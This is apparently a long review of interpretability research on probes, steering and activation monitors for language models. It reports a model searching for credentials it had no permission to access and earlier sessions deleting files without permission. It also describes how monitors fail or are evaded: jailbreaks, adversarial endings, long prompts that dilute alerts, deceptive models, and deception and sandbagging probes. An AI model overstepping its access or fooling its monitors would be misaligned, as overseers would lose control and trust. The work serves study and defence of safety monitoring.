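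The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in a BERT activation, and the random control did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two replacements that remove the target information more precisely.

Whether the model needs a property can also depend on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. The effect is small, but it means the claim that the model doesn't use phrase boundaries holds at most when the word is visible.

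Amnesic probing tests whether a behavior depends on some information. Activation patching tests whether that information is enough to produce the behavior. It copies part of an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. Steering is a cruder version of the same test because it adds a fixed vector instead of a value the model computed.

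### Detecting harm and producing a refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests and found that adding it to models' activations could make them refuse harmless instructions. This result made it seem natural to expect that one direction could be used both to monitor a model and to steer it.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) showed that the refusal direction is distinct from the harmfulness direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. A monitor based on the harmfulness signal matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, across several kinds of jailbreak.

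The separation between harmfulness and refusal is useful for a misuse monitor. A successful jailbreak stops the model from refusing, so a monitor that read only the decision to refuse would tend to miss the cases that matter most. A harmfulness signal can remain after the same jailbreak because it alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The activation change that accompanies a refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. When the harm direction was added at layer 10, the effect faded before the output. The model could therefore detect harm in every language tested and still refuse unevenly across them. But the harm direction would make a weak monitor for a different reason. The two groups' averages were at most 0.95 standard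 deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if both groups are normally distributed.

### The angle between detection and control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) measured the angle between the direction that detects a behavior and the direction that controls it, for two behaviors of Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model. One behavior was wrapping JSON answers in the marks that set off a block of code, which the model always did when asked for JSON data. The researchers took the vector that the final layer uses to score an opening brace and subtracted the vector for the code marks. The resulting vector separated wrapped from unwrapped answers. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. The same vector detected and controlled the wrapping, so the angle was 0°.

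The other behavior was inventing answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a probe separated questions about real and invented things with an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers built a detection direction from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and a control direction from refusal words such as "cannot". The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. A mean-difference direction, which also separated the questions perfectly, had a cosine of −0.06 with the control direction.

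Steering with these detectors worked poorly. Adding the mean-difference direction made the model refuse less and invent more. The direction built from cautious words cut invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent. Amplifying an SAE feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times did not increase refusals, and ablating the 500 neurons that best distinguished the questions changed nothing. Removing the detection direction just before the output left the model's next word essentially unchanged. At that point the model was about to repeat part of the invented name, and the rest of the activation was typically about 12 times as large as the part along the detection direction.

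Tilting the detection direction 15° toward the control direction worked better. On a new set of questions about invented but plausible events, refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent, with one false alarm in 55 questions about real things. So the model could act on the information, though it usually didn't.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle doesn't show in advance whether a probe's direction can steer. The two hallucination detectors were about 83° apart, so there was no single detection direction to measure from. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so angles near 90° are unremarkable. Even for format, a direction built from average activations was nearly at right angles to the one that removed the wrapping. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about invented things, although the cosine between the two directions was only 0.20.

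The direction that controls format also detected it almost perfectly, but the direction that controls hallucination detected it with an AUROC of about 0.7. A developer who insisted on monitoring a direction that controls the behavior would therefore have replaced a perfect hallucination detector with a mediocre one. The perfect detector might still fail on other questions, because part of its success may come from rare spellings. The length of the vector that represents a name at the input, before the model has computed anything, was enough to sort 83 percent of the questions.

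### Why good probes often steer poorly

One steering direction may look better than another only because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering along each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences, then compared directions at strengths that caused the same change. Their directions ran in small steps from the noise-canceling probe described earlier to the mean difference.

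At the main layer in each of three models, probes for truthfulness and sentiment worked best near the noise-canceling end, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked better closer to the mean difference. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Some directions between the two steered better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

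The earlier example with two coordinates, a = s + n and b = n, shows how this happens. The best probe has weights (1, −1) because subtracting b cancels the noise in a. If later layers read only a, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes a by 1, while a push of length 1 along the probe changes it by only 0.71. The rest of the push changes b, which those layers don't use, so the weight on b that makes the probe accurate doesn't help when w is used for steering.

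A direction's effect also depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, consider a small push v and ask how much it raises the total probability of words that express a concept. To a first approximation, the change is

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a change in the activation into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The last factor, alignment, measures whether the push favors the concept's words.

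The middle factor, responsiveness, depends only on the context. If the concept's words have a total probability P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). That is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so the same push can be 50 times weaker where the concept's words are very unlikely. Sadeghi and Becker's results fit this pattern. When they steered three models toward answering "I don't know", the abstention rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

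Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, such as trust and geographic locations, in four models. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The effect also depended on position. In a prompt about a blue box and a green box, steering toward green had 3.2 times as much effect at the earlier word "green" as at the end of the prompt. A failed steering test at one position is therefore little evidence that steering would fail at others.

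They also trained what they call causal probes, which can use only the 128 directions to which the output is most sensitive on average. Median steering performance improved in all four models, by between 17 percent (Llama) and 118 percent (Gemma). Median accuracy at detecting a concept was 90.4 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for ordinary probes, which means about 55 percent more mistakes (an error rate of 9.6 percent instead of 6.2). Ordinary probes are therefore the better choice for a developer who only needs detection. The restriction also guarantees only that the output is sensitive to the chosen directions, not that the model normally uses them to express the concept.

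### Two readable signals with different links to behavior

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, for example over whether to answer in JSON or plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10 percent of these conflicts. Before the model wrote anything, a probe on its activations predicted which side it would follow with 97 percent accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions reached 80 percent, so the activations carried information beyond those labels.

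To steer the model, the researchers trained one probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the probes' directions. Adding the average direction raised the share of coherent answers that followed the developer from 13.2 to 53.0 percent. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes across these conflicts raised the share to only 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition. Averaging may keep what the four probes share and cancel what is specific to each conflict. Even so, the share barely changed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment, and the researchers tested steering on only one model.

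With one setting, 27.6 percent of all answers appeared to follow the developer, but 98.3 percent of the output consisted of repetition loops. Without checking the quality of the text, researchers could have mistaken a broken model for a successful intervention.

In the other study, the signal was readable but had little connection to the behavior. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for the realization effect, people's tendency to take more risk after an unsettled loss than after a settled one. They computed a mean-difference direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing an outcome as settled and the other describing it as still open. The settled version scored higher along this direction 91 percent of the time on 756 new pairs, and 81 percent of the time on the prompts that asked for a bet or an investment.

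Steering along this direction did not reliably change the model's choices. On a scale of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, steering toward "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, and steering toward "open" also raised it, by 12. The median change was zero in every test. These tests used a single layer and steered only the last token, so steering at another layer or position might have worked.

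Comparing scores and wagers without steering is more useful for judging the direction as a monitor. Across all prompts, wagers were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in score. This difference fell to 5 francs after the researchers controlled for prompt features such as topic and amount. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the difference in score and the difference in wager was only 0.07. Predictive tests on matched prompts were therefore enough to show that the direction is a fair monitor of whether an outcome is settled but a poor monitor of risky betting.

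A steering test can also fail because of how it was designed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe with an AUROC of 1.000 whose direction had no consistent effect when added in small amounts. The unsteered model never told the truth in the situations tested, so the experiment could detect an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease.

### Steering through a path the model doesn't use

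Makelov and colleagues found that an intervention can succeed by activating a normally inactive part of the model. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and is (1, 0) when a property is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. The first coordinate has no effect on later layers. The second would affect them, but it is always zero.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. As a probe, it separates the two cases perfectly. To patch along v, an experimenter starts from the "absent" activation and replaces only its component along v with the one from the "present" activation. The result is

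(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes as if the property were present. The direction can be used to detect the property and control the output, but the model never uses it for either purpose. Ablation doesn't expose the problem, because removing the component along v from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the output.

Copying the whole activation exposes the problem, because replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the second coordinate at zero and so has no effect. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where the model identifies who receives a gift. A direction in one part of the model seemed to encode the positions of the names, even though that part contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that this problem is less likely in the residual stream, which most probes read.

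Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the example, the part along v changes the second coordinate by +1 and the part perpendicular to v changes it by −1, so the total is zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an opposite effect.

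Methods that search for the most effective direction tend to find such parts. In one small model, a direction trained to change the answer to a question about a movie review changed it about three times as much as copying the entire final activation did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of copying the activation instead of maximizing the change, most of the excess disappeared. So a larger steering effect is not by itself better evidence that the model uses a direction.

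Mean-difference directions carry less of this risk because they include only coordinates whose averages differ between the groups. In the example, the mean difference points along the first coordinate alone, and adding it has no effect, which is the correct result.

### A risk feature with two effects

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies these tests to a frontier model. In one coding session, the model lacked credentials it needed to finish a task and looked for them in places it had no permission to search. An SAE feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search and strongest at the riskiest steps. Anthropic's researchers reran the session while turning this feature up or down.

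Turning the feature down reduced the search because the model didn't consider the risky method and tried to finish the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, turning up a feature of this kind moderately led to more misbehavior, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused.

Anthropic proposes that these features represent both the forbidden action and the idea that it is wrong. In this account, steering at low strength makes the action more salient, while at high strength the negative association leads to refusal. The ten emotion directions closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and intense, which fits this account, although even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

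The sign of a steering effect can therefore mislead someone about what a reading means. In the unsteered session, high readings came at the riskiest moments, but someone who saw only that turning the feature up reduced the search could conclude that high readings are reassuring. A reading reflects the states the model reaches by itself, and steering can push it into other states with different consequences.

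Anthropic tested emotion directions on internal coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive action and let the model continue many times. Unexpectedly, steering toward peaceful or relaxed emotions led to less written deliberation and more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia, or toward traits such as caution and perfectionism, had the opposite effect. In unsteered sessions, positive emotions were also more active on average before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

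The steering results and the readings agree, which is better evidence that calmness is really involved than steering alone would be. But this doesn't show that calmness is a good alarm. A model may be equally calm through long stretches of harmless work, and we can't tell from an average difference between two groups of sessions how many false alarms a threshold would cause. The risk feature has a less regular causal effect but may well be the more useful monitor.

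### Whether a monitor has to read a cause

Failed steering is no reason to reject a monitor that has passed relevant predictive tests. A thermometer can detect a fever even though cooling the thermometer won't cure it, and a monitor can work the same way. Suppose some internal state leads the model to deceive and also leaves a trace that later layers don't use. A probe on the trace can predict deception perfectly, even though steering or ablating the trace doesn't change the model's behavior.

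Successful steering does not replace those tests. It shows that pushing activations along a direction can produce the behavior, perhaps at a strength or through a path that never occurs in normal use. The behavior may also have several causes, only one of which the monitor reads. The behavioral-readout view is right on these points, because steering measures the effects of an intervention, while a monitor's error rate applies to runs without one.

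Whether the model uses what the monitor reads matters when the link between the reading and the behavior can break. Suppose a model deceives whenever a coordinate c is high, and a second coordinate t copies c but affects nothing. Probes on c and t have the same AUROC. If later training pushes t to zero, the probe on t fails while the deception continues. Pushing c to zero would lower the score of the probe on c, but it would also stop the deception, unless the model has another way to produce it. This is the best argument for preferring a monitor that reads a cause of the behavior, and it applies most directly when developers train a model to lower its monitor's score. Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview.

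Ordinary training can also change a reading. Galeone and colleagues compared Gemma 2-2B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Before that training, questions about real things scored 23 points higher along their detection direction than questions about invented things, but afterward they scored 50 points lower. The direction was almost the same in both models, so a monitor calibrated on the earlier version would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order on the later one. Evidence of causal involvement can also become outdated. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training.

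The link can also break when the model has more than one way to produce the behavior. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) warns that a monitor tied to one feature will silently miss cases that arise through another pathway. Ablation can reveal this risk. If the model still deceives after an experimenter removes the probe's direction, deception can occur without the signal the monitor reads, though the test doesn't show how often this would happen naturally.

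How much such a result matters depends on what could remove the signal in deployment. If the model is fixed and its users can't see or influence the score, testing the monitor on fresh labeled cases is more informative than an ablation. The ablation matters more if developers plan further training, or if attackers can search for inputs that lower the score. In either case, the developer should check whether the harmful behavior continues when the score falls, and repeat both tests on each new version of the model.

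## Do monitors built on understood features generalize better?

Researchers can test the disagreement between the two views by building two monitors for the same task and scoring both on data unlike the training data. One monitor uses parts of the model whose role researchers understand, and the other uses whatever separates the training examples. If understanding lowers the error rate, the first monitor should do better. In the experiments so far, "understanding" has meant anything from a tested account of how the model solves a task to a list of machine-written labels.

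### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had the most complete understanding of the mechanisms involved. Their monitors predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer a question correctly. Earlier research had worked out the steps that lead to the answer for two of their five tasks: completing a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and saying whether a price lies between two limits. For the other three tasks, which were factual questions, multiple-choice exams and an instruction-following task, researchers knew only part of the mechanism.

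In the price task, a correct answer depends on two intermediate facts: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. To find where the model stores the first fact, the researchers looked for a small set of directions that pass a swap test, a form of activation patching. They copied an activation's component along these directions from the model's run on one question into its run on another. If the directions hold the fact, the answer should change exactly as it would if that fact alone had changed. The researchers adjusted the directions to make this happen as often as possible.

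Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same swap to judge a new answer. Suppose the new question asks whether a price of 5 lira is between 3 and 8, and the model has already correctly answered "no" when asked whether $4 is between $6 and $9. The lira price is above the lower limit but the dollar price isn't, so copying the fact "above the lower limit" from the lira question into the dollar question should change the dollar answer to yes. If the answer stays no, the model probably didn't compute that fact in the usual way for the lira question, and the monitor predicts an error. The method repeats this with several verified questions and averages the results.

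Counterfactual simulation doesn't need examples of wrong answers. That would be valuable in a safety monitor, since developers may have no examples of the failure they fear most.

To create a distribution shift, the researchers changed details that don't affect the right answer, such as the currency sign or the language of the names, and kept the changes that made the model less accurate. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. But it reruns the model many times for each answer, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation.

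A cleaner comparison is to fit the same kind of probe in two places, at the last token of the prompt, which is a common default, and where the swap test located the intermediate fact. The table gives both probes' AUROCs after each change.

| Task and change | Last token of the prompt | Location found by the swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Prices, typing errors | 0.84 | 0.86 |
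| Giving sentences, names in another language | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Giving sentences, new wording | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Factual questions, another language | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Factual questions, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Exam questions, different option symbols | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Instruction following, longer prompt | 0.83 | 0.83 |
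| Instruction following, new wording | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the last four rows the two locations apparently coincide, so no improvement was possible. Over the other six rows, the average rises from 0.70 to 0.81. Without any shift, the two probes tied on prices (0.955) and factual questions (0.895), so an ordinary held-out test gave no reason to prefer the causal location on those tasks. Huang and colleagues also mapped which parts of the model predict correctness. Many parts predicted it on familiar inputs, but few still did after a shift, and those few coincided with the parts that affect the answer.

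However, some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it gets the answer right. On the reworded giving sentences, a probe on background information, which the known mechanism doesn't use, scored 0.75, higher than the probe on the causal location.

Two differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with the steering experiments, in which directions chosen for their influence on the output made worse detectors. Huang and colleagues used causal tests only to decide where to read, then fitted the probe freely within that space. They also measured performance after a shift in the data, where a probe that is slightly less accurate on familiar data may still perform better.

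The implications for a deception monitor are less clear. In the price task, correct answers come from one known procedure, so a departure from that procedure is a warning sign. Researchers have no comparable account of how a model answers honestly or how it deceives, and until they have one, they cannot build the kind of deception monitor that these results support.

### Choosing components by their descriptions

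Yoo and Skapars studied deception itself, with much less understanding of the features involved. The transfer scores mentioned earlier for their role-playing probe were 0.874 for false denials of insider trading, 0.706 for reports that concealed it, and 0.606 for sandbagging. The activations contained enough information to do better, since probes trained directly on each of the three datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only the 100 principal components taken from the role-playing data.

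They then asked whether a probe trained only on role-playing could do as well if it used fewer components. They started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, always fitting the weights on role-playing examples. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. On the two harder datasets, the AUROC rose by 0.22 and 0.23, close to the level of probes trained on those datasets. The search uses labeled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer wouldn't have in advance, so the result shows only that a good subset exists.

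Yoo and Skapars next tried to find such a subset using the components' descriptions. GPT-5-mini, the language model that wrote the descriptions, also rated from 1 to 10 how useful each component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars told the model to give surface cues low ratings. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs.

A probe on those 19 components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78 percent of the gap between the original probe's score and the search result of 0.929. On sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing 25 percent of the gap to the search result of 0.832. The third dataset left little room for improvement.

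The size of the subset can't explain the whole gain, because the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both harder datasets. The 81 unselected components also did worse. A comparison with random sets of 19 would also have been useful, because a probe with fewer inputs may overfit less and the training set had only 231 clearly labeled examples.

The ratings were right about some components and wrong about others. One component that contrasts denial and deflection with specific details got a 6, and the search had picked it for both harder datasets. Another that contrasts talk of medical leave with project updates got a 3 for depending on vocabulary, but the search had picked it for the same two datasets.

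Without an ablation test, the gain isn't evidence that the model uses the chosen components to deceive. The descriptions helped by narrowing what the classifier could use. They reflected a person's or language model's expectations about which contrasts would hold in a new setting, information the small training set couldn't provide.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found the same difficulty with SAE features. They used a standard set of reading-comprehension questions to look for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. The best single features were about 80 percent accurate on that set, and a plain probe was about 90 percent accurate. Both transferred erratically to other datasets. The plain probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where a few features did well. At an earlier layer, good features existed for three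 of the other datasets, but they weren't the ones selected using the first dataset. Combining more features improved accuracy on the original questions but not on new kinds.

### Dictionary features against plain probes

The broadest comparison is less favorable to understood features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a probe to the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared it with five standard methods that read the raw activations, including logistic regression.

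One study tested whether SAE probes add anything to the standard methods. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, first with SAE probes among the options and then without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with randomly flipped labels, they did no better than logistic regression.

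Eight of the datasets came with a shifted test set, for example in another language. A probe on labeled features should have had its best chance on these, but plain logistic regression usually generalized better. The researchers suspected that some of the features were surface cues. On three tasks where the SAE probe did badly, they had one language model label the top eight features and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. They concluded that the third task needed all eight. The losses from the shift were much larger than these gains, so surface cues weren't the main problem.

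In one task, which was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", the best feature was labeled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was less active in all of them and inactive in French. The label was roughly right, but it omitted that the feature responded most strongly to English. Finding this restriction required testing the feature on other languages, which is the kind of test the behavioral-readout view calls for.

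In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks held out of training. A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes on about 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on data like their training data but clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

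The team also trained plain probes on the dictionary's reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h. This lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on the new data. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that helped the probes mainly on the new data, and a monitor restricted to what its dictionary can represent loses that information.

Smith and colleagues had expected sparse probes to ignore surface cues, but in hindsight they doubted their reasoning. A dictionary may have features for surface cues as well as for danger or violence, so limiting a probe to a few features does not favor the right ones. Harmful intent may also not reduce to a few simple concepts, even in a perfect dictionary.

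Tillman and Mossing trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment and violence in passages of text. With enough training data, an SAE probe that used the maximum strength of each of about 1,000 features across the passage beat a plain probe on the last token. The researchers then trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, or trained them on single messages and tested them on conversations, or the reverse. For a given score on familiar data, the SAE probes did worse than plain probes on the new data in two of the four cases.

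A third method generalized better. It adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and fits a plain probe to the activation at the end of the prompt. These prompted probes matched or beat ordinary last-token probes in all four cases. They rely on the model's ability to interpret the question, so nobody needs to identify a feature or mechanism. However, they take extra computation, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a deceptive model could respond to the question by hiding information.

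### Where dictionary features did better

Two studies found that features helped under a large distribution shift. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary 2024 Anthropic report, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect requests related to bioweapons. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, the classifier trained on features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on raw activations. On prompts written by people, the classifier trained on raw activations did slightly better.

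In the other study, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built monitors to detect personal information in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it used synthetic ones. SAE probes lost much less accuracy on real messages than plain probes did. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on the other, without any labeled features. Goodfire calls the features in its probe very interpretable but reports no analysis of them, so it is unclear whether understanding the features contributed to the result.

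The choice of dictionary may explain part of the disagreement. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary on extra biology text, and Goodfire trained its own on English and Japanese, the languages of the real messages. Tillman and Mossing used no text chosen for their tasks. The dictionary can't be the full explanation, because Smith and colleagues also trained on relevant text and still did worse than the plain probe.

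The choice of baseline also affects the result. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the maximum of each feature over all tokens, as Bricken and colleagues had done, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat plain probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent once the plain probes could also use all the tokens, through a weighted average with learned weights. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the team's final results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, agrees that the baseline affected this comparison. It warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to how the probes pool tokens, since the studies also differ in their features and classifiers.

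Even when an SAE probe wins a comparison, the concepts in the dictionary may contribute little to the result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* froze a dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on five features of this dictionary scored 0.768 on average, compared with 0.849 for a fully trained one. Learning the directions improved the score, but much of the performance didn't depend on it.

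### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and plain probes seem to improve with model size. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognize high-stakes conversations and tested them on a set of human conversations with an assistant. Every probe's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower than on familiar data. The probe with learned weights over tokens scored 0.755, while McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 on the same test set with a 70-billion-parameter model. An advantage for understood features on a small model could shrink or disappear on a larger one, where plain probes have little room to improve.

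*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied the effect of size more systematically, with 20 models from five families and up to a million labels for each. Wu and Wei fitted formulas to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the probe error, 1 − AUROC, of the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases. A developer can therefore often predict how well a probe will do on a larger model without explaining what the probe detects. But neither study included a monitor built on understood features, so they can't show whether the comparison differs for larger models.

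### Interpretation as a debugging aid

Feature labels have been more useful for finding faults in training data than for building the monitor itself. Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks was among the features that best separated their harmful and harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. Other formatting differences, such as closing brackets, also distinguished the two sets. The team removed these differences before training the probes reported above.

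The plain probe of Smith and colleagues scored 0.999 partly because of interpretation, since SAE features helped to improve its training data. That data also included harmless tasks that contain harmful text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. Wang and colleagues trained their malicious-request probes on two collections with different styles, and those probes failed on new collections. Better training data may explain the difference.

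Bricken and colleagues also used a feature's label to attack a monitor. One feature that counted heavily toward "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. The researchers wrote three endings in that style and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the classifier trained on features and the one trained on raw activations classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Endings based on the raw-activation classifier's largest weights mostly thanked the reader for help, and they had far less effect. Examining features therefore exposed a serious weakness in the raw-activation classifier, even though it didn't use them.

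Finding a spurious cue in a dataset doesn't always require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature for punctuation that separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset usually ended with a period and the human ones with a space. They later found the same cue by running a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. SAE features still have an advantage because they can separate several cues that a plain probe would combine into one score.

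Features can also expose wrong labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the official labels and was often right. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25 percent of the labels. On those examples, the single feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But logistic regression had also identified many of the wrong labels.

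The evidence that monitors generalize better when they read a mechanism comes from simple tasks whose mechanism researchers already knew. On those tasks, reading the mechanism added about 0.11 to the AUROC when the causal location differed from the default one. For deception, using feature descriptions to choose the classifier's inputs added 0.18 on one dataset and 0.06 on another. For harmful requests, the best monitor was a plain probe trained on data that interpretation had helped to clean. A developer should look for odd features before training, turn each one into a test, and choose which monitor to deploy based on scores on shifted data.

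## What monitors inside deployed models have shown

Google and Anthropic both use activation monitors with their commercial models. Their reports describe how much compute such monitors use, how often they raise alerts and what they catch. The reports also describe problems that rarely come up in small experiments, such as prompts with nearly a million tokens.

### A misuse probe for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, which also resemble ordinary programming questions. For example, one of the harmless test prompts is a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a known software flaw.

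The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including very long prompts. They made long attacks by placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or near the end of a huge body of open-source code. Ordinary long prompts, built the same way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe is linear and averages its scores across all tokens. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The probe the researchers selected for further experiments computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. The attention probe and the selected probe aren't linear, because they first pass each activation through a small neural network. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the input.

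| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
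| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks hidden in a story, missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because the harmless tokens pulled the average score below the alert threshold. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 4, every harmless token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alert when the average is above 0. The average is 1.5 with 100 harmless tokens but about −1 with 900,000, so the monitor misses the longer attack.

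Learned weights help only up to a point. If the attention probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens still have only a tenth of the total weight in the long prompt, and the score is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5

The best window of ten tokens scores 4 in both prompts, so the selected probe would catch both.

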